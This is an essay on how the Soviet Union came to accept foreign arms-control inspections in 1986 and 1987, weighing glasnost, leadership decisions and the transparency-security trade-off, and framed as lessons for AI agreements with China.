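# Glasnost and the inspection of Soviet weapons under INF and START, with its lessons for AI agreements with China

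## Soviet secrecy and the problem of checking treaties before 1985

Glasnost, usually translated from Russian as "openness", was Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of making Soviet public life more open. Gorbachev became leader in 1985, introduced the policy in 1986 and 1987, and widened it until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. During the same years, his government let foreign inspectors into missile bases and a missile factory, gave the United States detailed data on its forces, and admitted that a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke a treaty. Earlier Soviet governments had refused foreign inspectors for decades. It is not obvious that the opening at home made the inspections possible. The answer matters for any agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) that the United States might seek with China, which is also a closed state, meaning that its press, courts, parliament and citizens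 cannot freely reveal or check what the government does.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a party keeps an agreement. A state can collect some of this evidence alone, using satellites and radars that need no access to the other side's territory. Diplomats call this remote monitoring national technical means. Other evidence requires the other side's cooperation. In an on-site inspection, foreign inspectors visit a place on the inspected state's territory under agreed rules. In a data exchange, each party formally declares the numbers, types and locations of the items a treaty covers. Deep verification is verification that needs the inspected state's consent, either to foreign access or to the release of detailed data from inside sensitive sites. Inspectors usually start from the declaration, so they have the most trouble with undeclared sites, which the state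 has left out even though covered activity goes on there.

Three treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union matter most. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two small defence sites (one after 1974), with at most 100 interceptor missiles at a site. It also restricted radars, because large ones take years to build and would be the slowest part of a nationwide defence to finish. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward.

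The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were carried on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. The treaty therefore provided for inspections at bases and introduced portal monitoring, in which inspectors are permanently stationed at a factory's gates to check what leaves.

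START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, cut each side's long-range nuclear forces to at most 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying at most 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Each side also had to share most of its telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

### The Soviet record on inspection, 1928 to 1985

Two Soviet foreign ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), wrote *Verification*, a history of the Soviet position since the 1920s, for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research while that position was changing. They are frank about Soviet secrecy but less frank about Soviet negotiating motives, and they blame the Americans and British for nearly every breakdown in the nuclear test talks. In 1985 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *The politics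 of verification*, which covers many of the same talks from outside and serves as a check on their account.

In the late 1920s the Soviet Union proposed arms inspections and most Western states opposed them, the reverse of their later roles. In February 1928 the Soviet government proposed a draft convention on complete disarmament. An international commission of delegates from parliaments and workers' organisations would supervise it, and the commission's rulings would bind every party. Retired officers and large shareholders in arms factories could not serve. When the preparatory conference rejected the draft, Soviet diplomats produced another on 23 March that asked only for partial cuts. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, this was the first official Soviet text to propose on-site inspection, which would be international and take place wherever there was well-founded suspicion of a breach.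 It also called for permanent "working control" at plants that were winding down arms production. Most of the Western states rejected it in April 1929.

The American government strongly opposed foreign inspection. The Secretary of State's instructions for the preparatory commission, which Kokeyev and Androsov cite from the American diplomatic papers for 1926, ruled out inspection or observation by any foreign body or individual. The Soviet Union offered to admit foreign inspectors even though it was a one-party dictatorship, while the United States refused them despite being a democracy with a free press. But the offer demanded little of the Soviet government, because nobody accepted it and no Soviet arms plant had to let inspectors in.

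The American and Soviet governments swapped positions after the Second World War. The American Baruch Plan of June 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority, with the United States giving up its weapons in stages as the control system began to work. Five days later, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed prohibiting the weapons first and settling the methods of control afterwards. Kokeyev and Androsov concede that Soviet diplomats also wanted terms that would let their country catch up in atomic research if the Americans kept the bomb. The two sides argued into the 1960s over whether disarmament or control should come first. The Soviet side regarded inspecting weapons without abolishing them as espionage. SIPRI quotes a Soviet ambassador who compared the Americans to people arguing over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

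In May 1955 the Soviet Union changed its position and offered control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament, as a guard against surprise attack. The American delegate welcomed the change, but his government then suspended the talks and later withdrew its own earlier positions. In July President Dwight Eisenhower made a different proposal, Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would fly reconnaissance aircraft freely over each other's territory and exchange blueprints of their military establishments.

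The Soviet government rejected the proposal. It argued that a map of Soviet strategic sites would help the United States aim its nuclear weapons, at a time when American superiority was large enough to make a disarming first strike conceivable. SIPRI found support for this argument in American documents, which show that in 1955 the US Strategic Air Command had the weapons for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces and that its main obstacle was poor targeting data. The same documents show that American leaders seriously feared a Soviet surprise attack. The same photographs would have helped the United States both watch for such an attack and choose targets for its own.

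In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to avoid the problem by proposing general and complete disarmament within four years. Inspectors would gain more access as weapons were eliminated, and could go anywhere once disarmament was complete. In 1961 the American and Soviet governments agreed on joint principles for disarmament, but immediately disagreed about whether inspectors could count the weapons that remained. The American negotiator, John McCloy, insisted that they must. His Soviet counterpart, V. Zorin, replied that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but resolutely opposed control over armaments.

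The main dispute in the talks on banning nuclear tests was over the number of on-site inspections. Distant seismometers can detect an underground explosion but cannot always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Western side wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on the territory of each nuclear power in the talks, while the Americans and British asked for 20. By early 1963 the Western demand had fallen to seven, each covering up to 500 square kilometres. The Soviet Union was offering two or three, plus three unmanned seismic stations that foreign experts could visit.

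American negotiators treated the number of inspections as a technical question, while the Soviets treated it as a political one. SIPRI reports that the Americans had an undisclosed fallback of six, and that a growing body of American experts thought three would deter cheating. It also warns that these figures understate how far apart the two sides were. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty needed no inspectors, and both sides continued testing underground.

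From then on, agreements covered what each side could monitor on its own. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a RAND Corporation analyst's paper, traces the phrase "national technical means" to these test-ban talks and credits the word "technical" to the Soviet side. Soviet spokesmen were still calling intelligence satellites unlawful in 1960, but by July 1963 Khrushchev was suggesting them as a substitute for inspectors. In 1970, during the strategic arms talks, Soviet negotiators flatly rejected on-site inspection, which the Americans had been privately ready to do without since 1968. The ABM Treaty and its companion 1972 agreement on offensive missiles therefore relied on national technical means. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them by deliberate concealment, but nobody settled where such monitoring ended and espionage began.

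One exception was a 1976 treaty on underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. It limited single explosions to 150 kilotons and group explosions to 1.5 megatons, and it required each party to give the other information and access to the sites. Kokeyev and Androsov call these provisions forerunners of on-site inspection. The concession was narrow, because such explosions took place outside the weapons test ranges and visitors would probably have learned little of military value. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, and the access clause was not applied before then.

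In further talks on a complete test ban between 1977 and 1980, negotiators agreed that a party could request an inspection and that the other could refuse if it gave reasons. In the SALT II talks on strategic arms, the Soviet side also handed over official figures for its bombers and missile launchers, and its chief delegate remarked that he had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. Even so, when the United States proposed short-notice inspections of government facilities for a chemical weapons ban in the mid-1980s, Soviet officials condemned the plan, and a Soviet military journal called Western proposals for greater transparency "legitimized espionage".

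Soviet governments did discuss inspection. SIPRI cites a count in which 6 of 9 Soviet verification proposals included some intrusive method, compared with 20 of 22 American ones. Diplomats on both sides made many of these proposals expecting the other to refuse.

Kokeyev and Androsov explain the Soviet refusals differently for the periods before and after nuclear parity. Until about 1970 the Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power, and they find its caution understandable. After it reached parity they call the same caution an anachronism, and they think the two sides could have agreed on better verification in the 1970s. They blame a "cult of secrecy" that grew out of Stalin's terror and hardened in the Cold War. If they are right, the obstacle in the later years lay inside the Soviet system. But a country with as many missiles as its rival may still worry about what an inspector could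 learn at a base, and a more general argument makes the Soviet refusals look less peculiar.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a transparency-security trade-off makes arms control agreements uncommon, even though states would save money by agreeing not to arm and inspectors could in principle catch any cheating. Access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that an adversary could use.

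Their model has two states, A and B. B may try to arm. A may monitor B and can respond to arming with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. In each period, A offers a division of whatever the two dispute, and B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in a new weapon. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. S is the cost of arming and conflict that a deal saves both sides.

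B keeps its promise only if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon, V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the saving that B forfeits, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the weapon works and B reveals it or because the monitors catch the attempt.

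Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring discounting, that an attempt costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, that success brings a gain of 50, and that the deal saves 10. The temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 4 when τ is one third, so monitors must catch at least one failed attempt in three. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites alone can meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. If satellites catch only one failed attempt in five, a deal requires B to open up to inspectors.

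Inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where the air defences are, which units are short of fuel and who guards the leader. Each increase in τ can therefore improve A's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise. The security requirement is that inspection stay below this ceiling. Suppose the ceiling in the example is a detection rate of one in four. Compliance needs a rate of one in three, so no level of inspection meets both requirements, and both sides arm. If inspections did not expose military weaknesses, there would be no ceiling, and in the model some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

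A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* gives the clearest case, in which two states, A and B, have no deal. Both know that B will arm, so staying closed doesn't hide B's intentions. B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and A would then offer it less.

Coe and Vaynman's main historical case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which was responsible both for concealing weapons work and for protecting Saddam. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Senior American officials read the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the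 United States invaded in 2003. The older explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he was still armed. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, hold that no evidence corroborates it. The case does not fit their argument perfectly, because Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

Inspections are a greater risk for closed states than for open ones. A government that hides corruption, shortages and dissent as well as weapons risks exposing all of them with every visit. Inspectors find few additional secrets in a country where newspapers already report on the army and the economy, and civilian firms own the relevant factories. Closed states also gain less from inspecting open ones. Perry quotes the journalist John Newhouse, who observed that the Soviet Union stood to gain little from direct access to a country that concealed so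 little.

There is good evidence that officials reasoned this way. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also risk exposing more sensitive American information. A secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency said the Soviets worried most that inspections would reveal targeting information. It also said Soviet leaders objected to any rival source of authority on their own territory, which fits the model less well. Coe and Vaynman report both. A larger arsenal or carefully limited inspections might ease the fear of attack, but neither would ease the fear of a rival authority, which comes from the way a closed state governs.

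### Three explanations to test

The Soviet Union stopped refusing inspections in 1986, when Gorbachev's government accepted them for military exercises in Europe. By then the country had a new leader and a press that was becoming freer, and American engineers were working on ways to inspect that revealed less. Any of these might explain the change.

Kokeyev and Androsov write that a new generation had set out to remake Soviet society through democracy and openness, and that foreign policy followed. Put generally, the claim is that deep verification requires political opening in the inspected state. If so, closed states should refuse such access, and access should widen only after domestic reform and shrink when the state closes again. A closed state that admitted inspectors to sensitive sites and let them stay would be strong evidence against the claim. The offers of 1955 and 1960 already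 fit the claim poorly because a closed state made them, but neither took effect.

A simpler view is that a leader's decision is enough to let inspectors in. SIPRI noted in 1985 that power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that a few people near the top could agree to take a risk, while an American president needed two-thirds of the Senate. According to Coe and Vaynman, in August 1986 the civilian members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, outvoted the head of the General Staff over inspections. If this view is right, access should come suddenly, by order, and may well come before any domestic reform. It should extend only as far as the leader orders and his subordinates obey, and a successor should be able to withdraw it. The view would be doubtful if access changed little from one leader to the next, or if a determined leader could not obtain it.

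Coe and Vaynman emphasize the bargain and the technique of inspection. Both sides must gain enough from the deal, and inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without seeing much else. The usual method is managed access, which means inspection under rules that let the host cover or withhold secrets unrelated to compliance. For the INF Treaty, American engineers devised a sensor that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one inside its canister. The argument's weak point is that the severity of the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing other secrets depends partly on who judges it. Soviet generals and politicians disagreed in 1986 about the danger of similar proposals, so a change of leader can look like a change in the bargain. The argument still makes distinct predictions. A closed state will accept deep verification where the gain is large and the inspectors' view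 is narrow, and it will refuse where other secrets are kept in the same building. Under the same ruler, access should differ from one weapon to another, and it should end when the deal is no longer worthwhile, even if the press is free.

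## 1986: the first inspections the Soviet Union accepted, and why

The Soviet government made two agreements in 1986 to admit foreign inspectors. In May it let a private American environmental group put seismometers near its main nuclear test site, and in September it gave 34 other governments the right to inspect military exercises on its territory. Neither agreement removed any weapons, but both went further than anything earlier Soviet governments had put into practice. Two years earlier, in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, Shearer (1984) was still answering Americans who dismissed inspection because they believed the Soviets would never accept it. Shearer, an Air Force colonel, wanted the United States to start by admitting Soviet inspectors without asking for the same in return.

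### The Stockholm agreement on military exercises

The agreement on exercises came out of a conference of 35 states that opened in Stockholm in January 1984. NATO and its Soviet-led counterpart, the Warsaw Pact, both held exercises with tens of thousands of troops, and a government could use one to intimidate a neighbour or to hide preparations for an attack. The NATO delegations proposed practical safeguards, including advance notice, observers and inspection. Andrei Gromyko, by now the Soviet foreign minister, opened by denouncing the United States. His delegation spent much of the next eighteen months promoting general declarations, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

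Little changed when Gorbachev took office in March 1985. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that Gorbachev wanted better relations with other countries but had no concrete plan, and that Gromyko carried on as before. Gromyko's successor, Eduard Shevardnadze, had no diplomatic experience. He drew on his staff's views and gave the negotiators in Stockholm more freedom. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev agreed to postpone discussion of naval exercises, which his delegation had wanted to include, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1986) the talks began to progress. Soviet delegates then accepted a yearly calendar of exercises, with details of each exercise provided at least 42 days ahead. In August the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, publicly accepted limited inspection, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*.

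At the end of that month Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, flew to Stockholm to announce that inspectors could enter Soviet territory. He was the first holder of his post to visit a Western country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. He addressed the conference in civilian clothes, as first deputy defence minister, and then put on his uniform for a press conference. The Politburo's civilian members had outvoted him on the decision that same month, and his announcement publicly committed the General Staff to a policy it had opposed. Hotta describes a "quiet war" between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff, in which Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and their negotiator overcame resistance from the military and from the KGB, the Soviet security service.

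Under his conditions, the Soviet Union would accept two inspections a year, and the inspectors would fly in Soviet aircraft and avoid restricted military areas. NATO asked for five inspections a year in each country and for aircraft from neutral states. As the deadline approached, the Soviet government called Grinevsky and the General Staff's delegate back to Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks* quoted a Soviet delegate who complained of making "one concession after another" and getting nothing in return. On 17 September the *New York Times* reported that the American government was ready to accept Soviet aircraft.

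Robert Barry, who led the American delegation, called that leak damaging when he testified to Congress two weeks later (transcript in Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). The final text required inspectors to use aircraft belonging to the state they were inspecting.

The agreement took effect on 1 January 1987 and covered Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains. Governments had to give notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops and invite observers from all the other states to most exercises with at least 17,000. A government that suspected a breach by another could send four inspectors for 48 hours to look from the ground, from the air or both. The host had no right to refuse, as it would have had under the terms discussed in the test-ban talks of the late 1970s.

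Soviet negotiators conceded much less on data. Barry told Congress that they had resisted exchanging information about the forces each side normally kept in Europe. They would not even identify the divisions taking part in an exercise, although NATO governments had done so in their own notices since 1975. An inspection allowed four people to observe one exercise for two days, whereas a full data exchange would have described the peacetime Soviet army everywhere west of the Urals. This is consistent with the argument that a closed state accepts inspectors where they can see only a little.

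The first inspection on Soviet soil took place near Minsk in 1987. The Soviet authorities had announced an exercise of 15,000 men, too few to require observers. American intelligence suspected a larger one, because units from both a tank division and a motorised rifle division were taking part. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reports that the American embassy's military attaché asked for an inspection and the Soviet authorities agreed almost at once. An American military aircraft flew four Army officers in from Frankfurt, picking up a Soviet navigator on the way. The officers spent two days crossing about 50 square kilometres in Soviet-supplied jeeps and helicopters. They did not enter any headquarters or command post and saw no communications units, but they saw enough to conclude that the exercise was as small as announced. The Soviets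 later carried out a similar inspection in Turkey.

NATO officers who attended Warsaw Pact exercises as ordinary observers that year had much the same experience. Soviet officers kept strictly to the rules, pointing out command posts without letting the visitors inside, while Polish officers were more forthcoming. NATO commanders invited their Warsaw Pact guests into command posts for map briefings. A West German officer on NATO's military committee admitted that the visits had taught NATO little it didn't already know, but he thought it more important that the Soviet side had done everything it had promised.

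The Stockholm inspections were deep verification only in a weak sense, because the inspectors went to fields and roads and stayed out of sensitive places. President Ronald Reagan welcomed the agreement on 22 September 1986, but said its inspection rules were very different from those he would require in an agreement to cut forces (Reagan Library, 1986). Soviet generals had opposed even these limited inspections. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, recalls that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted on-site inspection at Stockholm.

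### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The agreement on seismometers grew out of Gorbachev's decision in July 1985 to suspend Soviet nuclear tests. He invited the United States to do the same and said verification would not prevent a permanent ban. The Reagan administration declined, citing doubts about verification. It also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had signed that treaty but not ratified it. By the spring of 1986, Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

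Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed an experiment to address the American doubts. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, he suggested that American and Soviet scientists jointly run three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, obtained the government's approval for the basic idea within six days, and on 28 May he signed the agreement with NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind. Cochran recounted these events in a talk the following spring, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987).

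The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States at the time, according to *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, by the Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko (2018). On 25 June, however, the heads of both ministries joined Shevardnadze and others in signing a memorandum in favour of this project. The Central Committee of the Communist Party endorsed the memorandum on 9 July in its resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The American seismologists set up their first station the same day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987). The party's formal endorsement therefore came about six weeks after the project agreement was signed, when the Americans had already arrived.

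By the end of August the two teams were running three stations in Kazakhstan, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. They first used portable recorders and surface seismometers, most of them on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. American scientists worked at the stations in rotating pairs with Soviet colleagues. Soviet crews meanwhile drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there is less noise from the surface, for more sensitive high-frequency instruments. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the organisation's first-year cost as $2.4 million. NRDC expected the finished stations to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons.

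The stations could help settle the American accusation about the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of its P-wave, the compression wave that arrives first. Roughly,

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield, and a and b come from explosions of known size. The value of a depends on the rock under the test site. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the wave than the rock under Semipalatinsk, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from far away than an American one of the same yield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.8 and that the rock under Semipalatinsk adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who uses the Nevada value of a will then overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful 100-kiloton test will look like an illegal one of 240 kilotons.

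The American government had corrected for this effect, but according to Cochran the correction was too small. The Kazakh stations could measure the effect directly. A P-wave weakens by the same amount whether it travels from Nevada to Kazakhstan or from Kazakhstan to Nevada. The American government knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, so analysts could use recordings of them made in Kazakhstan to work out how much the path weakened the wave, and then correct their estimates of Soviet tests. Cochran said that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He was defending his own project, but other seismologists, using other data, had already concluded that the American government overestimated Soviet yields.

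The seismologists also wanted to know whether a cheater could hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt mine, a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 60 at low frequencies, though theorists had predicted 200. Amramina and Pilipenko write that the muffling was weaker still at high frequencies, which the new borehole instruments recorded. Three American seismologists had calculated that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on all tests above about one kiloton even if the cheater used cavities. The early Kazakh recordings agreed with the three seismologists' assumptions about how far high-frequency waves travel.

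The Soviet hosts gave the Americans maps and geological data and let them choose the station locations, but kept them out of the test site itself. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, it insisted on shutting the stations down around each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and restarting them required another visit the day after the test. Transport was so poor that in the first weeks the stations were not running about half the time.

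Cochran argued that these shutdowns need not defeat the experiment's purpose, which was to detect secret tests. The Soviet government had not announced its tests in the past. Now, in principle, it had to either warn NRDC before each test or let the instruments record it. But a host that could seal the stations for a week at a time could also explode a second device during that week, so a treaty would have needed tighter rules. The shutdowns also kept the Americans from recording Soviet weapons tests at close range, which would have told them more about each explosion than distant stations could.

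The American government was no more welcoming. In the autumn of 1986 it told the visiting Soviet seismologists that they could not go to the proposed stations around the Nevada Test Site unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring method, which tracks the shock wave with a cable close to the explosion. The Soviet government refused to let them attend, and the seismologists had to choose their sites in California from slides, rock samples and maps. Cochran complained that American scientists were freer to travel and do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists were in the United States. He told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that an official had given him a different reason, which was that the visitors did not represent the Soviet government. Either way, a free press and an elected legislature did not guarantee foreign scientists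 access when the president disliked the agreement they were working towards.

The Soviet government had political reasons for admitting the Americans. NRDC reported that several moderate members of Congress saw the project as a sign that the Soviet attitude to verification was changing. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, but Congress dropped the measure before it became law. NRDC was lobbying for a test ban and may have exaggerated its influence. Still, the Soviet Union stood to gain a great deal by allowing the three stations, which could not record Soviet tests.

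### Which came first, glasnost or the inspectors

Both agreements date from the very beginning of glasnost. The table sets the main steps side by side.

| Date | Foreign access | Soviet public life |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Gorbachev suspends nuclear tests and offers verification | Censorship remains in force |
| February 1986 | A Soviet general offers to let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles | |
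| April 1986 | | The Chernobyl reactor explodes, and the government at first says nothing |
| May to July 1986 | The Academy of Sciences signs with NRDC, and the first station opens | The party orders favourable press coverage of the stations |
| September 1986 | The Stockholm conference agrees on inspections | Dissidents remain in prison or internal exile |
| 1987 | American officers inspect an exercise near Minsk, and the two governments sign the INF Treaty | Journals begin to publish novels that the censors had banned |
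| 1989 | | Voters take part in the first contested national elections |
| 1990 | | A press law abolishes censorship |

Chernobyl showed how closed the state still was. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the government announced nothing for two days, until after monitoring stations in Sweden had detected the fallout. The Central Committee ordered the publicity for the seismic stations, telling its propaganda department to arrange an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, and a television report featuring the American scientists. Meanwhile, Amramina and Pilipenko recall, censors were cutting articles about the alleged breaches of the 150-kiloton limit out of the Western journals in Soviet libraries, including articles arguing that the Soviet Union had kept to it.

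When Barry testified on 1 October 1986, the commission's chairman, Senator Alfonse D'Amato, noted that the Soviet authorities had just announced the release of Yuri Orlov. Orlov had founded a Moscow group to monitor the human rights promises that the Soviet Union made at Helsinki in 1975. Another 41 monitors were still in prison, and the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov was in internal exile. D'Amato asked whether the concessions at Stockholm were part of a wider campaign for openness. Barry was doubtful, because he would have expected the Soviet government to appear more forthcoming on human rights if they were. He told the senators to judge it by what it did.

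Sakharov returned to Moscow that December and soon spoke at an international forum on disarmament. He explains in *Of Arms and Reforms* that *Pravda*'s loose summary of his remarks gave him another reason to publish the full text abroad. By then the Soviet government had already agreed to admit the inspectors and the seismologists.

The Soviet Union accepted both agreements in 1986 without free elections or a free press, so a closed state can admit inspectors before it allows either. Inspections and glasnost may still have been linked, because the people who admitted the foreigners were also starting to loosen censorship and may have regarded the two as one policy. The order of events can't rule that out. It also can't show how much access a Soviet government without glasnost would eventually have allowed, because the access granted in 1986 was limited.

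### Why the Soviet position changed

Gorbachev and his advisers called their foreign policy "new thinking". They held that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the Soviet Union could not make itself safer by frightening its rivals. Some of this thinking came from the army. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe secret General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 of a nuclear war in central Europe. Soviet doctrine called for an advance of 150 kilometres a day. The studies found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield and that most of them would die of radiation. The planners could not say so openly, because the Communist Party taught that socialism would win any war with capitalism.

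New thinking matters to the transparency-security trade-off because a ruler who thinks an attack unlikely will tolerate more inspection. In January 1986, Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser that year, wrote in his diary that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". He was describing the belief behind Gorbachev's new proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons. The leadership now saw less danger of an attack, although Soviet bases were as vulnerable as before.

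But new ideas about war did not lead everyone to the same conclusion about inspectors. Akhromeyev and his staff began drafting the abolition plan in the spring of 1985. In February 1986 General Nikolai Chervov, who had worked on it with him, offered to destroy Soviet SS-20 missiles in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO matched the move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Six months later Akhromeyev opposed inspections of military exercises. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that his plan was meant to remove American nuclear missiles from Europe while keeping the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. The Stockholm inspectors would see those conventional forces, which may explain why he was more willing to open a missile site than an exercise. Hotta adds that Soviet diplomacy changed little in the months after Gorbachev announced the plan. Gorbachev's new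 ideas had no effect in Stockholm until Shevardnadze and Grinevsky turned them into a negotiating position.

Economic strain gave Gorbachev a motive. Savranskaya and Blanton write that he considered the arms race ruinous for the Soviet economy, and Chernyaev wrote in his diary of freeing the country from its burden. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* also attributes his approach to nuclear weapons to his wish to lead the country out of stagnation. American officials saw the connection too. A paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, argues that halting the American arms build-up would help the Soviet Union modernise its economy and remain a superpower.

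Economic strain, however, only partly explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspections. The economy had also been in trouble under Gorbachev's immediate predecessors, who admitted no inspectors. The Stockholm agreement itself saved almost no money because it did not limit the size of anyone's army, and it could save money only indirectly, by leading to other agreements. A senior American delegate told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet government wanted a European disarmament conference to follow, and knew it would not get one unless the Stockholm talks succeeded. Economic strain can therefore explain why Gorbachev wanted agreements and was willing to grant access in exchange, but not why he found that exchange acceptable when the General Staff did not.

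The sources disagree most sharply about Chernobyl as an explanation. Amramina and Pilipenko call the accident a turning point for nuclear testing. They say it shocked public opinion around the world and made Gorbachev's wish to end testing more believable, even to people who had doubted his sincerity. Hotta, who studied the Soviet side of the Stockholm talks, concludes that the accident was not the decisive factor in the agreement there.

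The dates support Hotta's account. Gorbachev had promised verification of a test ban nine months before the explosion, and both the naval concession and Chervov's offer came in the first weeks of 1986. The firm commitments all came after the accident, though, and the NRDC agreement followed it by only 32 days. The disaster may have helped Gorbachev against officials who defended secrecy. But the effect Amramina and Pilipenko describe was mainly on how others judged Soviet intentions, and that would not by itself persuade Soviet generals to accept inspectors.

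The last possible explanation is the influence of scientists with foreign contacts. The best-known argument for it also challenges the idea that inspection depends on political opening. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) argues that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in changing Soviet policy in the 1980s, including policy on nuclear testing. He attributes this partly to the centralised Soviet system. Few people could reach the leader, but once he accepted an idea it could become policy quickly, because no independent legislature could block it. As Soviet institutions became more open after 1989, the advocates could campaign more freely but had less success in getting their proposals carried out.

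The NRDC agreement fits this account well. Velikhov had been discussing arms control with American scientists since at least 1983, and he had access to the leadership. In the ten months after Gorbachev first offered verification, no foreign instrument had reached Kazakhstan. Once Velikhov had a specific proposal, he got the government to approve it in six days, and the ministries that disliked such agreements complied. Cochran credited him with taking considerable political risk. In the United States, the same project ran into visa restrictions that its supporters in Congress could not remove.

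A sceptic can reply that Gorbachev had already made up his mind and found the scientists useful. He had staked his reputation on the test moratorium before Cochran came to Moscow, and the Central Committee's instructions to the press show how much it valued the publicity. Foreign contacts were also not new. Evangelista himself cites archival records of the party leadership handling requests in early 1960 for Soviet scientists to attend a meeting on nuclear testing organised by Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. Those contacts did not bring inspectors to Soviet territory, perhaps because the leaders of the time did not want inspections enough. The scientists also failed to save the moratorium, which Velikhov supported and Gorbachev ended in February 1987.

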